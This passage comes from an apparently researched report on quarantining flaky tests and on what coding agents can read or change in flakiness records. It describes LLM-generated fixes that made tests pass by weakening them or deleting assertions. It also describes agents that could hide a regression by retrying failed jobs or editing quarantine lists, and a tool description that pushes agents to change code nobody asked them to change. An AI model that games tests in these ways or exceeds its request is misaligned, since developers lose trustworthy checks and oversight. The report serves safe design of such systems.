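| It reproduced the failure | 798 | 71.6% |
| It produced a fix that passed its checks | 380 | 47.6% |
| Developers accepted the fix | 197 | 51.8% |

Overall, FlakyGuard produced accepted fixes for 17.7% of the tests that entered it. In the illustrative queue, that would be about 7 of the 40 new tests each week. If those 7 left after 2 weeks instead of 10, the number in quarantine would fall from 400 to 344. The real benefit could be smaller, because the tests an LLM can repair may be the ones developers would have repaired quickly anyway.

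Developers rejected almost half of the fixes, although all had passed the automated checks. Some fixes ignored the team's standard helper code, and some arrived after a developer had already repaired the test. Others made the test pass by weakening it. A few removed assertions, the statements that check the result, and one easy fix for a missing call was to stop requiring the call. A test with no assertions would also pass 1,000 runs, so fixes need review by someone who knows what the test is for.

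### Releasing a repaired test

A release rule has to distinguish repaired tests from flaky ones that happened to pass. GitLab asks developers to find and fix the cause, run the test more than 100 times on their own machines, and watch it for a week after it leaves quarantine. If it fails again, they must quarantine it immediately. A test that enters quarantine three times becomes a candidate for permanent removal.

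As of July 2024, Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, used a script that checked the past 15 days of CI results each week and reported the flakiest tests, with a threshold of 2%. Developers could return a repaired test to normal use after 50 consecutive runs without a flaky failure. If they couldn't repair a test, they took it off the main dashboard or deleted it from CI.

If runs are independent, the chance that an unrepaired test passes by luck is:

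| Test's flaky failure rate | 50 clean runs | 100 clean runs | 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | Almost 0 |
| 0.2% (once in 500 runs) | 90% | 82% | 14% |

A test right at Flutter's threshold would therefore pass the release rule more than a third of the time without any repair. GitLab's runs take place on developers' own machines, and Microsoft's developers could rarely reproduce flaky failures locally, so fifty runs in CI may be better evidence than a hundred on a laptop. GitLab's extra week of observation is valuable because the local runs may miss flaky failures.

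If a test is still flaky 15 days after developers close its issue, Flutter's script files the issue again. The script looks at 15 days of results, so waiting that long also keeps failures from before a repair from triggering a new report.

Requiring more clean runs keeps repaired tests in quarantine longer. If CI runs a test once a day, 50 clean runs take about 7 weeks. With 40 tests entering quarantine each week, roughly 280 repaired tests would be there waiting to qualify for release. Running each test 50 times overnight would remove most of that delay, but it would miss failures that depend on the time of day or on conditions that change from week to week.

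Tests left in quarantine too long also become harder to release. A few months after Slack began disabling tests automatically, developers were struggling to re-enable them because the recorded failure was out of date or the feature had changed. Slack's next step was to rerun disabled tests regularly, separately from the main builds, and re-enable those that were no longer flaky. Microsoft's system also releases tests that stop flaking, but if the cause hasn't been found, the flakiness may return.

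## The bugs that quarantine can hide

While a test is in quarantine, a regression that only this test would catch can reach users. The argument for accepting that risk has four premises:

1. A failure of a flaky test is weak evidence of a fault, so ignoring it loses little.
2. Other tests cover the same behaviour and catch most of what the quarantined test would have caught.
3. The quarantine is short.
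4. Sparing everyone else the false alarms is worth more than the protection that is still lost.

The evidence is good that quarantine saves other developers time. It is much weaker that other tests fill the gap.

### A practitioner's case for quarantine, and its critics

Li Haoyi, who built the first systems for managing flaky tests at Dropbox and at Databricks, gives an unusually strong defence of quarantine in *How To Manage Flaky Tests in your CI Workflows* (Li, 2025). He considers it too expensive to keep flaky tests from entering the codebase. A test that fails 1% of the time needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of failing at least once. Running every test 300 times on each change would turn a 5-minute suite that costs $1 into a 25-hour suite that costs $300.

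He accepts that quarantine also hides real breakages, but argues that the lost coverage "costs you nothing". When enough tests are flaky, developers can't tell which failures are real and merge their changes anyway, so a regression would get through even without quarantine. Quarantine only saves them the effort of deciding which failures to ignore.

Like Facebook, Li also makes an argument about incentives. Quarantine spares other teams the false alarms, while the owner loses the test's protection and can decide how urgently to restore it.

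Practitioners disagree about this. For *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), Habchi, Haben and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners with an average of 16 years of experience, only four of whom used quarantine. One of those four, an engineering manager at a music company with over 200 million users, called it dangerous because developers can abuse it and the number of working tests suddenly drops. A staff engineer at another company considered it bad practice because it means ignoring a possible bug without investigating it. He thought it moved the problem from the developer to the user, who isn't part of Li's bargain between teams.

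The engineering manager agrees with Li that people start to ignore flaky tests and then introduce real bugs. They disagree about whether a company should automate ignoring these tests or try to stop people from doing it.

Li's claim that quarantine has no downside holds only if developers already ignore every failure of the test. It is fairer to compare quarantine with automatic retries, which Li also recommends. Under a rule like Google's, which reports a failure only after three in a row, a test that flakes 1% of the time would raise a false alarm once in a million runs if attempts are independent. Quarantining this test would give up real protection to avoid a very rare false alarm. Li's argument is much stronger for a test that flakes half the time, which would still raise a false alarm in one run out of eight under the same rule.

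### What flaky tests revealed at Chromium

*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* provides the most detailed evidence on whether companies can safely ignore flaky tests. The researchers collected 10,000 consecutive builds of Chromium from March to December 2022, all from one Linux "tester", a part of the CI system that only runs tests. When a test failed, CI reran it up to five times. If a rerun passed, CI labelled the test flaky in that build and did not block the build. If every rerun failed, the build failed, and the researchers called the test "fault-revealing".

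All 10,000 builds contained flaky tests, and 2,415 contained at least one fault-revealing test. The study's text gives averages of 178 flaky tests per build and 2.7 fault-revealing tests per failing build, but a figure caption gives 250 and 1. The average for flaky tests must be closer to 178, because each flaky test in a build has at least one flaky failure, and the data contain only 1,833,831 flaky failures, or 183 per build. The caption's figure of 1 may be a median, since a build with 579 fault-revealing tests would raise the average.

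Overall, 99.1% of the failures were flaky, which strongly supports the premise that one failure is weak evidence of a fault. It doesn't follow that the tests themselves are poor at finding faults:

| Tests | Number | Revealed a fault at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky in at least one build | 23,374 | 897 | 3.8% |
| Never flaky | 186,156 | 1,446 | 0.8% |

A flaky test was about five times as likely as a reliable one to reveal a fault, probably because tests that exercise more of the product have more ways to both flake and find bugs. Suites with flake rates between 0.1% and 1% also found far fewer bugs than flakier ones, according to what appears to be a reader's comment on Listfield's post. The commenter suspects that stabilizing a test can stop it from exercising the code that has problems.

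Over nine months, 96% of the flaky tests revealed no fault, so quarantining them would have hidden nothing that the reruns could confirm. But nobody could have known in advance which tests would be in the 4% that did reveal one.

### What the study's percentages measure

The study's best-known result is that a classifier would have missed 76.2% of the failures caused by faults. The researchers trained it on the first 8,000 builds to recognise flaky tests from the words in their source code, then applied it to the failures in the last 2,000 builds. It labelled 1,768 of the 2,320 failures from fault-revealing tests as flaky.

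By the usual measure, precision, the classifier did only slightly better than calling every failure flaky. Of the failures it called flaky, 99.2% really were, compared with 98.9% of all failures.

Of the 1,768 missed failures, 1,305 came from tests with no flaky result in the first 8,000 builds. A quarantine system that relied on past results would have had no basis for quarantining those tests. The other 463, or 20% of the 2,320, came from tests that had flaked before.

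Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues (2024), in *230,439 Test Failures Later*, restate the result as the share of regressions that Chromium would have missed by ignoring all failures of flaky tests. That is wrong, because most of the missed failures came from tests that had not been flaky. The study has other figures that are closer to what they describe:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 76.2% | Failures from fault-revealing tests that the classifier called flaky (1,768 of 2,320) |
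| 20.0% | The missed failures whose tests had flaked in the first 8,000 builds (463 of the same 2,320) |
| 38.3% | Fault-revealing tests that were also flaky in at least one other build (897 of 2,343) |
| 81.7% | Failing builds with at least one fault-revealing test that had flaked earlier (1,974 of 2,415) |
| 73.1% | Failing builds in which every fault-revealing test had flaked earlier (1,766 of 2,415) |

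A summary box in the study calls the 38.3% a share of "all tests", but it is a share of fault-revealing tests. The 897 tests are only 0.4% of all tests. The same box calls the 81.7% a share of builds, but it is a share of failing builds. For the two build figures, the text refers to earlier builds and the table to "other" builds, so the counts may include tests that flaked only later.

If Chromium had ignored every test that had ever flaked, it would have missed about 20% of the test failures that pointed to faults, and it would have lost the only warning in up to 73% of failing builds. These percentages probably differ so much because one serious breakage can make hundreds of reliable tests fail in a single build, while most failing builds have only a few failing tests. Neither percentage is the share of regressions that would have been missed, because one regression can break many tests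 and many builds in a row.

### Faults with the wrong label

The defenders' best reply to these figures is that some of the "faults" were probably flaky failures. If 20 of the 178 flaky tests in a typical build failed half of their attempts on good code, each would have a 1 in 64 chance of failing all six attempts, and at least one would do so in 27% of builds. That is more than the 24% of builds that actually failed.

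The same research team had suspected this earlier. *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,000 Chromium builds and found persistent failures in tests that had recently flaked. The researchers suspected that CI had not rerun these tests enough, and they removed the failures from their data. In the later study, they kept such failures and relied on Chromium's labels, but acknowledged that some might be wrong.

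Keeping the failures means that some that happened by chance are counted as faults, but removing them excludes the cases in which a flaky test may have caught a real bug. Still, about four fifths of the 897 tests would have to be mislabeled before flaky tests were no better than reliable ones at revealing faults.

A flaky label can also hide a real bug. One Chromium test checks that the browser can print an oversized image without crashing. It timed out after 31 seconds, then passed on a rerun, so CI labelled it flaky. Developers found that the test requests a huge amount of memory, which sometimes crashes the browser's graphics process. It is a matter of judgement whether the test is unreasonable or the crash is a bug that could affect users, but CI counts the test as flaky either way.

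Habchi and colleagues asked a senior researcher how her team had discovered some failures caused by memory problems, and she said the failures had appeared at the customer's site. After the customer complained, she reran the relevant test many times and reproduced the bug. The team may not have quarantined the test, but treating its occasional failures as flaky would have hidden the bug.

The risk of hiding such a bug is greatest when a reliable test becomes flaky. Li reports that most of the flaky tests he saw at Dropbox and Databricks had been stable for days, weeks or months, and presumes that a change to the application or the test made them flaky. If the application changed, automatic quarantine may hide a new intermittent bug just after the test has detected it.

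### Whether other tests cover the gap

The Chromium data give little support for the idea that reliable tests will catch the same real faults that flaky tests find. In 1,766 of the 2,415 failing builds, no test with a clean record revealed the fault, assuming there was one.

However, the study covered only one of Chromium's 47 testers, so a reliable test on Windows or Android might have caught some of the same faults. The best direct evidence for the defenders is from Apple, which reported that using its flakiness scores reduced fault detection by less than 1%, though it covered only two services.

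Tests that check the same behavior may also enter quarantine together. Parry and colleagues found that most flaky tests in their Java projects failed in clusters, and that these clusters spread across several test classes. Suppose three tests check that a shop sends confirmation emails, and each spends 2% of the year in quarantine. If they enter quarantine independently, all three are quarantined at once only 0.0008% of the time. If all three depend on the same unreliable mail server, they may enter and leave together, and then for 2% of the year, or about a week, none of them can block a change that breaks the emails.

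Before quarantining a test, the system could fairly easily look up which other tests run the same code and how many of them are already in quarantine. Tests that run the same code may check different results, so a person who knows the product would still have to judge the important cases.

### How much a longer quarantine loses

The premise that quarantine is short is often false, since GitLab allows up to three months and developers in one Microsoft project had fixed only 9% of their flaky tests. The Chromium figures allow a rough estimate of what this costs. If 3.8% of flaky tests reveal a fault in nine months, a company that always has 400 tests in quarantine would expect

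400 × 0.038 × 12/9 ≈ 20

of them to miss a fault each year. Halving the average stay would halve the number to 10.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Some of Chromium's faults were probably flaky failures, and several tests may miss the same fault, which would make the estimate too high. But one test can also miss several faults in a year, and the count leaves out intermittent bugs. Li would reply that the owner can repair an important test sooner. This works if the owner knows what the test protects and has time to repair it, and a large backlog suggests that many owners don't.

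### What a failure message can settle

A company might avoid much of the loss if it could ignore only the flaky failures of a flaky test. It could try to identify them by comparing each failure with earlier ones, as experienced developers do when they recognise an error. Alshammari and colleagues evaluated this approach on 498 flaky tests from 22 open-source Java projects.

The flaky failures came from an existing dataset of 10,000 test runs per project. To get true failures of the same tests, the researchers used a tool to plant small faults in the code and kept only the failures that recurred in all 20 reruns. They ended up with 80,530 flaky failures and 149,909 true ones. The paper's introduction gives 147,613 true failures, but only the higher count, added to the flaky failures, matches the total in the title.

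Flaky failures were extremely repetitive. When the researchers compared the type of error and the stack trace (the list of function calls that led to it), they found only 763 distinct patterns, and 99.8% of flaky failures matched another from the same test. They then tested three ways to use this repetition:

| Method | Flaky failures recognised | True failures wrongly called flaky |
|---|---|---|
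| Match the error type and stack trace to earlier failures of the same test | 46% | 5.7% |
| Train a decision tree on simple features, such as the error type | 97% | 3.2% |
| Compare all the words in the error type and stack trace, giving rare words more weight (TF-IDF) | 99% | 1.0% |

The matching method classified a failure as flaky only if it matched an earlier flaky failure and no true one. In five projects, it never misclassified a true failure as flaky, but in a WebSocket library it misclassified almost half of the true failures.

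The matching method's accuracy depended heavily on how specific the error was. When a test failed because it couldn't find a server's network address, the method recognised 9,052 of 9,054 flaky failures and mislabelled no true ones. But in three projects, this error appeared only in true failures, so a rule learned in one project may not work in another. For the general error that Java reports when a check in a test fails, the method recognised only 21% of flaky failures, and 22% of true failures looked like earlier flaky ones.

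Some tests, like the shop's email test, report the same error for a slow machine and for a real fault, so a familiar message isn't enough to tell which one occurred. Adding detail to the message, such as whether the shop had tried to send the email, could help, and Alshammari and colleagues recommend including this kind of information.

To compare these methods with quarantine, suppose that flaky tests produce 10,000 failures and that 100 of them are real, roughly the proportion at Chromium. Quarantine would ignore all 100. At the rates in the table, the word-comparison method would report about 99 of them along with about 135 false alarms, which would be a very good trade for most companies.

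Companies will probably get worse results in practice. All the failures came from a single version of each project's code, and the word comparison benefited from line numbers, which change when developers edit a file. The word comparison also needs examples of true failures, which are rare for most tests. Every planted fault had to cause a failure in all 20 reruns, so the evaluation didn't test whether the methods catch intermittent bugs. Alshammari and colleagues cite a system for SAP HANA that recognised 76% of all flaky failures, and 96% of the failures it labelled flaky were flaky.

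Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses a simpler version of this idea. Treeherder, the site where its developers view test results, stores every failure line from the main branches for three weeks and marks unfamiliar lines as new. According to *Understanding Treeherder Results*, this finds nearly all regressions, though many of the new lines come from intermittent failures. Mozilla gives no error rates. A quarantine system could do the same, suppressing only a quarantined test's familiar failures and letting an unfamiliar one block the change.

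### The bugs that nobody has counted

No company seems to have published a comparison that shows whether unblocking developers is worth the remaining loss. The benefits are fairly easy to count. Microsoft and Atlassian report how many test sessions or builds their systems rescued, and Parry and colleagues cite an industrial case study in which developers spent up to 1.28% of their time repairing flaky tests. The comparison also requires the number of bugs that reached users because a test was in quarantine, and the harm they did. Li doesn't give that number, and neither do the Chromium studies, which count test failures rather than bugs in released software.

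The nearest evidence comes from Firefox. Rahman and Rigby (2018), in *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, compared the test results of Firefox builds with the crash reports that users later sent:

| Builds | Median crash reports, beta version | Median crash reports, final version |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failing test | 508 | 291 |
| At least one flaky test | 514 | 234 |
| At least one test that often fails | 585 | 780 |

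Builds in which every test passed had a median of two crash reports. Rahman and Rigby conclude that ignoring test failures is related to a dramatic increase in crashes. This association is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the ignored failures caused the crashes. A build that many people use will collect more crash reports, and it may also go through more tests, which gives it more chances to fail one. Differences in use and testing could account for much of the increase in crash reports.

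The error rate of suppression is also unknown. Alshammari and colleagues point out that Microsoft's system appears to use error messages to decide which failures to suppress, but that its published description does not evaluate how often it suppresses a real failure.

A company that keeps running its quarantined tests could measure this with data it already has. Whenever developers fix a bug that reached users, they could find the change that introduced it and check whether a quarantined test began to fail more often after that change. If so, they could run the test repeatedly on the code before and after the change to confirm that it would have caught the bug. The result would be a minimum, because users don't report every bug and developers can't trace every report to a change. A company that skips its quarantined tests would have to rerun each relevant test on old versions of the code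 to find out what it missed.

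## Whether coding agents can read or change the flakiness record

A coding agent whose change fails a test has to decide whether its edit caused the failure, so it needs some of the test's history within minutes. How much of that history the agent can see depends on how the company has connected it to the flakiness record.

Suppose an agent has edited the shop's checkout code, and the email test fails in CI. The agent may have any of four degrees of access:

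| Degree of access | What the agent can learn or do |
|---|---|
| Final build status only | It learns whether the build passed. If CI suppressed the email test's failure, the agent sees only a pass. |
| Labelled test results | It learns that the email test failed and that the test has a flaky label. |
| Queries of history | It learns, for example, that the test fails in 4% of main-branch runs, and with which error messages. |
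| Permission to change a test's status | It can quarantine, skip or release the test. |

A flaky test can also fail because of a real fault. The test's failure history is much more useful than a "flaky" label for detecting this, because the label is the same after one failure or five. If a test normally fails 4% of the time and has now failed five times in a row, the agent's edit is a much more likely cause than bad luck.

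An agent can also be allowed to change a test's status without being able to see its history. This is true of any agent that can edit code in a project that keeps its quarantine list in the repository.

### Lists and annotations in the repository

Chromium keeps its lists of accepted outcomes alongside the code, and GitLab does the same with its quarantine tags. Both are ordinary text, so an agent needs no special tool to read them. For example, Android's *TEST_MAPPING* for the component that displays web pages inside apps configures CI to run two groups of tests before submission, leaving out every test annotated "FlakyTest".

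The agent still has to know where to look. If it opens the source of a failing test, it will see the annotation, but it needs the settings file to learn that CI skips the test before submission. A failure message won't normally point to either file, so an agent that runs the test directly may spend a long time debugging a failure that would never have blocked its change.

An annotation like this one may also carry very little information. The bug number and reason are both optional, and without them the annotation is identical for a test that fails once in 500 runs and one that fails every other time. Chromium's lists are more specific because each line names the outcomes to accept and can be limited to one kind of machine.

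An agent that can edit these files can also remove a test from the gate by adding an annotation or a line to a list. The edit appears in the change under review, so a reviewer can object, but only if someone reads the change. Slack's system automatically approved its own code changes that disabled tests, and a company that did the same for an agent's changes would lose this safeguard.

### Chromium's public history and Brave's skill

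Most large companies keep their test history private, but anyone can query Chromium's. LUCI Analysis, which is used in Chromium's CI to help determine whether to exonerate a failure, requires no login for public data. Brave, which makes a browser from Chromium's code and runs many of the same tests, has written an agent skill called *Check Upstream Flake* that uses this service. A skill is a set of instructions, often with a script, that an agent loads for one kind of task. Copies of Brave's skill appear in public skill directories, and one directory lists it as part of brave-core, Brave's main repository.

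The skill's script looks up a test by name and counts its results in Chromium's CI, over the past 30 days by default and 90 at most. It then calculates

flake rate = (failed + flaky) / (passed + failed + flaky),

leaving out skipped tests, and gives one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Flake rate in Chromium | What Brave advises |
|---|---|---|
| Known upstream flake | 5% or more | It is safe to disable the test in Brave |
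| Occasional upstream failures | 1–5% | Consider disabling it, though it may need investigation |
| Stable upstream | Under 1% | Look for a cause in Brave's own code |
| Insufficient data | Fewer than 10 results | Investigate by hand |
| Not found | None | The test may exist only in Brave, or under another name |

The "stable" verdict is probably the most valuable, because it gives an agent that would have blamed flakiness a good reason to keep looking. If a test passes more than 99% of the time in Chromium but keeps failing in Brave, Brave's changes are the likely cause.

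The "known upstream flake" verdict is less reliable because the formula counts consistent failures as well as flaky ones. Suppose a test has 10 results a day in Chromium, and a regression there makes it fail every time for two days. Over 30 days it has 20 failures in 300 results, or 6.7%, so the script reports a known flake even if the test has never flaked. Meta's score avoids this mistake by separating failures that pass on a retry from those that don't.

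Small samples cause a similar problem, because a single failure in 20 or fewer results puts the failure rate at 5% or more. A test that fails 1% of the time has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs, and a single failure would be enough to count it as a known flake.

Brave acknowledges that the data cover Chromium's CI and not its own, that the two projects may name a test differently, and that the script counts results without comparing error messages. The script therefore can't distinguish one kind of failure from another. If a test times out in 6% of Chromium's runs but crashes every time in Brave, the script still reports a known upstream flake, and the advice is still that disabling the test is safe.

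A developer who disables a test on this evidence should use the narrowest list that applies, such as one for a single platform, and record the flake rate in a comment so a reviewer can check the claim. The skill's "disable-model-invocation" setting normally stops an agent from loading the skill unless a person asks for it. An agent working alone may therefore never run the check, although the setting doesn't prevent it from querying the public service directly.

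### Tools that return results, labels or history

Several CI and testing vendors now let agents read the flakiness record through MCP. Their tools differ mostly in how much of the record they return.

Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps became generally available on 5 August 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). The tool list from the earlier preview includes tools for a build's status, logs and test results, but none for flaky tests. Azure DevOps marks flaky tests in its full test results, but it is unclear from the list whether an agent receives that mark. Microsoft cautions that the list may lag behind changes to the server.

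Cypress makes a tool for testing websites. According to its *flaky test management*, an agent can ask which tests in a run were flaky, and the answer directly shows whether failures are regressions or known flakiness. That claim is too strong, because a test that fails on a new race condition can also be labeled flaky.

CircleCI offers a tool called find_flaky_tests. Glama's *find_flaky_tests*, a page in a public directory of MCP servers, reproduces its source code. The code gets a list of flaky tests from CircleCI's analytics service, keeps only each test's name and job number, and fetches the result of that test in that job. The agent therefore learns that a test is flagged as flaky, but little about its history. It gets the details of one run per entry and no flake rate.

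The code also handles missing data badly. If it can't find the named test in the job, it returns every failing test from that job, so a real regression can end up in the list of flaky tests. If the job is missing or CircleCI rate-limits the requests, the code leaves the test out without warning the agent. An agent therefore shouldn't take a test's absence from the list as evidence that the test is reliable.

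The tool's description could also lead an agent to change code when a developer only asks which tests are flaky. Agents read such descriptions when deciding how to use a tool, and CircleCI's includes the instruction that the agent "MUST analyze the flaky test data and implement appropriate fixes". Some of these unrequested changes could make the tests worse, as when Uber's FlakyGuard made tests pass by weakening them.

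PolicyLayer sells access controls for agents. Its *find_flaky_tests* repeats the same description and rates the tool low risk because it only reads data. The rating is correct for CircleCI's records, which the tool can't change, but it doesn't cover what an agent may do to the code after reading the order.

CircleCI's own demonstration, *Fix flaky CI tests by chatting with your IDE* (Thompson, 2025), was more careful because the developer first asks for the flaky tests, then asks for a fix as a separate step and reviews it before applying it. The example test fails about half the time, so five or six runs are enough to expose it. The advice to confirm the repair with "a few more runs" works for that test but not for rarer failures. A test that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing five more runs without any repair.

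CircleCI has since deprecated the standalone server that contained this code, and its documentation from 27 July 2026 directs users to a hosted server or one built into its command-line program. A CircleCI product page still lists find_flaky_tests among the hosted tools, but the company may have rewritten the tool's description. CircleCI also offers Chunk, an agent that, according to the company's documentation, generates a fix for a flaky test, validates it and opens a pull request. A developer who assigns Chunk this task has asked for a repair.

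Buildkite, another CI company, gives agents more of the history. *Buildkite MCP Server can now find your slowest and flakiest tests* describes the company's list_tests tool, which returns each test's reliability, durations, number of runs and counts of each result. An agent can choose a period and a branch, and filter by owner or state. *Inspect a build's tests with the Test Engine API and MCP Server* describes a related tool that returns the same figures for one build. Other tools fetch individual runs, with full error messages and stack traces for failures.

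This is enough for an agent to compare a new failure with earlier ones, which a label alone doesn't allow. The agent has to make that comparison because a test may have low reliability either because it is flaky or because somebody broke it last week, and sorting tests by reliability puts both kinds at the top.

Buildkite's *MCP tools overview* lists 21 tools that can make changes, such as starting a build or editing a pipeline, but none changes the status of a test. All the tools for test data are read-only, and most need a token with permission to read test suites.

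Two other products provide flakiness history that agents can use to repair tests. CloudBees' *AI Assistance* describes a command that exports several weeks of flakiness scores, with their week-to-week changes, for a developer to pass to an agent. Trunk's *fix flaky test* gives an agent an analysis of one test's past failures, along with recommended fixes. A rising score is useful for ranking repairs, but it may also be the first sign of a new intermittent bug in the product being tested.

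### Permission to change a test's status at Datadog

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, documents more extensive agent access than the other companies do. An agent can search for flaky tests and get each one's failure rate, category, owners and effect on CI. It can also read the rules for automatic quarantine, such as the failure rate at which a test qualifies and which branches count, so it can work out why a test has its current status, information the other tools don't provide.

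A further tool lets the agent change the record. Datadog's *Getting Started with Software Delivery MCP Tools* gives four possible states:

| State | Effect |
|---|---|
| Quarantined | The test runs, but CI suppresses its failures |
| Disabled | CI skips the test |
| Fixed | The record marks the flakiness as resolved |
| Active | The test returns to normal use |

Using this tool requires a specific write permission and the user's explicit approval. Datadog can check the permission on its own servers, whatever the agent does. But approval normally happens in the program that runs the agent, and Datadog does not explain what enforces it. Buildkite warns its users that the labels marking a tool as read-only or destructive are only hints, and that companies shouldn't assume a destructive tool will trigger a request for approval.

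One approval can also cover many tests, because the tool accepts several at a time. One of Datadog's example prompts is a request to quarantine every active flaky test in a repository. A person who approves that request is unlikely to check what each test protects.

A test's status can always be changed back, as Datadog stresses, but restoring it doesn't remove a regression merged into the main branch while the test was in quarantine. The test would fail once it was active again, and someone would then have to search all the changes made since the quarantine began to find the cause.

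Datadog also publishes two skills that use these tools. The first investigates one flaky test. It collects 30 days of failures, the most common error messages and stack traces, and the number of pipelines affected, then recommends a fix, quarantine or escalation to the owning team. It asks for approval before changing anything. When the cause is unclear, it recommends quarantine. This default is questionable because the product itself may be at fault, and escalation would at least put the question to someone who knows the code.

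The second skill investigates pull requests that fail CI. For each failed job, it checks whether the same failure has already occurred on the main branch or other branches, then classifies the failure as flaky, an infrastructure problem or a regression. This resembles Chromium's exoneration, and it too can dismiss a real regression as flaky if the test often flakes.

The table below shows the greatest access that each product or project documents. Most of the documentation pages are undated, and their details may change without notice.

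| Greatest access | System | What an agent gets | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status and test results, perhaps without labels | Microsoft's Azure DevOps server | Build status, logs and test results | Preview list, before August 2026 |
| Labels | Android's settings file | The rule that excludes annotated tests | Undated |
| Labels | Cypress | The flaky tests in a run | Undated |
| Labels | CircleCI's find_flaky_tests | Flaky tests, with one stored result each | Demonstration May 2025; tool list undated |
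| History | Brave's skill | Up to 90 days of Chromium's results | Undated |
| History | Buildkite | Reliability, result counts and failure details | Undated; mentions version 1.24.0 |
| History | CloudBees | Weekly scores and past results | Undated |
| History | Trunk | Analysis of past failures and suggested fixes | Undated |
| Change of status | Datadog | History, rules and four states to set | Undated |

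### Indirect ways to change the result

An agent without permission to change a test's status can often get a similar effect by other means, most simply by retrying the failed job. Datadog, Buildkite and CircleCI all offer tools for this, though Datadog allows at most two retries per job over seven days.

Even two retries can be enough to hide a bug. Suppose an agent's change introduces a race condition that makes one test fail half the time. After the first failure, the chance that at least one of two retries passes is

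1 − 0.5² = 0.75,

or 75%. If CI accepts the passing retry, the change can merge. If the company's system also applies the retry rule to unmerged changes, it will record the test as flaky. The agent has then altered the flakiness record without any tool for editing it, and the next agent to query the record will find evidence that failures of this test are harmless.

An agent that can close bug reports may also be able to release tests from quarantine. Microsoft's internal system, for example, releases a test when someone closes its bug. Permission to change the pipeline gives an agent even broader control. Buildkite has one tool that edits a pipeline's configuration and another that unblocks a waiting job, and either could let a change proceed without the test that should have stopped it.

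Read-only access to the flakiness record is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. Buildkite notes that restricting its MCP server doesn't restrict an agent's other credentials or tools. Those can give an agent broad access. CircleCI's local server, for example, exposes the company's entire command-line program, including direct calls to its API.

It can also be hard to find out who made a change. CircleCI's deployment guide for its older server compares giving each developer a separate token with sharing one. Separate tokens identify the developer in the audit trail, while a shared token leaves only a single identity. Neither shows whether the developer or their agent acted. If a company wanted to review only the tests that agents had quarantined, its flakiness record would need to store whether a developer or an agent quarantined each test.

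### What instruction files tell agents about flaky tests

Access to the flakiness record is of little use to a coding agent that doesn't know about it. Many projects now keep instructions for coding agents in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agents read at the start of a session. This file is the natural place to explain where the record is and when to consult it.

Buildkite's suggested entry for this file names the organisation and its pipelines but doesn't mention flaky tests. An agent could work out from the tool names that it can look up a test's reliability, but it has no instruction to do so before changing code.

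Chromium has a directory for coding agents, with shared prompts, skills and approved MCP servers. The directory's README doesn't mention flaky tests. Chromium's *Agent Skills* lists ten skills in one release, on subjects such as fuzzing (testing with random input), trace analysis and writing change descriptions. None is named for flaky tests, although a prompt or a more general skill could contain guidance on them. One of the ten concerns Chromium's documentation, which includes the pages on disabling tests and accepting failures.

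Brave has packaged Chromium's flakiness data for agents more visibly than Chromium has. Brave may need the data more, since its developers regularly have to decide whether a failure came from Chromium or from their own changes.

At MongoDB, which makes a database, an engineer has proposed instructions for a different problem. Qu, in *Add test determinism and verification guidance to AGENTS.md*, reports that tests written with the help of agents have been a recurring source of flakiness. He attributes nearly all of it to five mistakes:

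- checking the work of a background task without waiting for it
- using a fixed wait that is too short on a slow or busy machine
- expecting exact values from statistics that depend on timing
- using random values that can't be reproduced, or workloads that barely trigger the condition being tested
- relying on something that another test left behind

The first two are the same faults as in the shop's email test. Qu gives no counts, so the proposal doesn't show whether agents make these mistakes more often than people do. These mistakes are also common causes of flakiness in human-written tests, including those at Microsoft and SAP.

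Qu also objects that agents treat one passing run on a developer's machine as proof that a new test works. The proposal adds three checks: the test must fail when the agent removes the fix it is meant to verify, pass repeatedly, and pass in slower versions of the build. The first check is especially useful because it would expose a test with no real assertions, which repeated runs can't do. The proposal doesn't specify how many times to repeat the test, and a few dozen runs would miss most tests that fail 1% of the time or less.

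These instructions would reduce the number of flaky tests that agents create. They don't cover what an agent should do when an existing flaky test fails, or where it could find that test's history. The ticket is assigned to a team backlog rather than a person, so it is unclear whether MongoDB has acted on it.

Flutter's *analyze-github-flake* skill is for studying reports of existing flaky tests. The agent may read the report and the linked builds, sort the failures into distinct types and summarise them. It must not modify any file or try to find the root cause in Flutter's code. Under CircleCI's tool description, an agent with much the same data is supposed to repair the tests. An agent's instructions can therefore affect what it does with a flakiness record as much as its permissions do.

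### What is public about Google, Meta and Microsoft

GitLab's *Automated Reporting of the most flaky tests* describes how its engineers use the company's Duo agent with flakiness data. An engineer gives the agent a link to a flaky-test report, which draws on queries of past pipeline failures, and asks it to fill in a triage template. If satisfied, the engineer asks the agent to post the result as a comment. The agent thus helps interpret the record, but the engineer decides what to add to it.

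The public documents described here don't show whether internal agents at Google, Meta and Microsoft receive flakiness data. Chromium's README links to a guide to coding with AI agents, but only Google employees can open it, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers flaky tests. Chromium's public results and Flutter's skill are poor evidence about the rest of Google, because both are open-source projects with their own tools, while most of Google's code is in a private repository.

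Microsoft quarantines its own tests with an internal system separate from its commercial Azure DevOps server, so its engineers may have tools that the server lacks. Thummalapenta's 2022 description of the internal system covers the flaky labels that developers see on pull requests. An agent that reads those pull requests might see the same labels, depending on how Microsoft has connected it.

Facebook's 2020 account of its flakiness score describes tickets for test owners and graphs for developers. It doesn't mention coding agents, but it predates today's agents, so the omission isn't evidence of what Meta's agents can read now.

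## What a coding agent should do with a known-flaky test

When a quarantined test fails on a coding agent's change, the failure doesn't block the merge, so the agent may have the last chance to notice a regression. But an agent that reacts to every such failure will waste time and may damage working code. The right response depends mainly on how closely the test is related to the change.

### Three policies for what the agent sees

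A company can hide quarantined results from its agents, show them labeled as advisory, or show each test's full history and let the agent judge.

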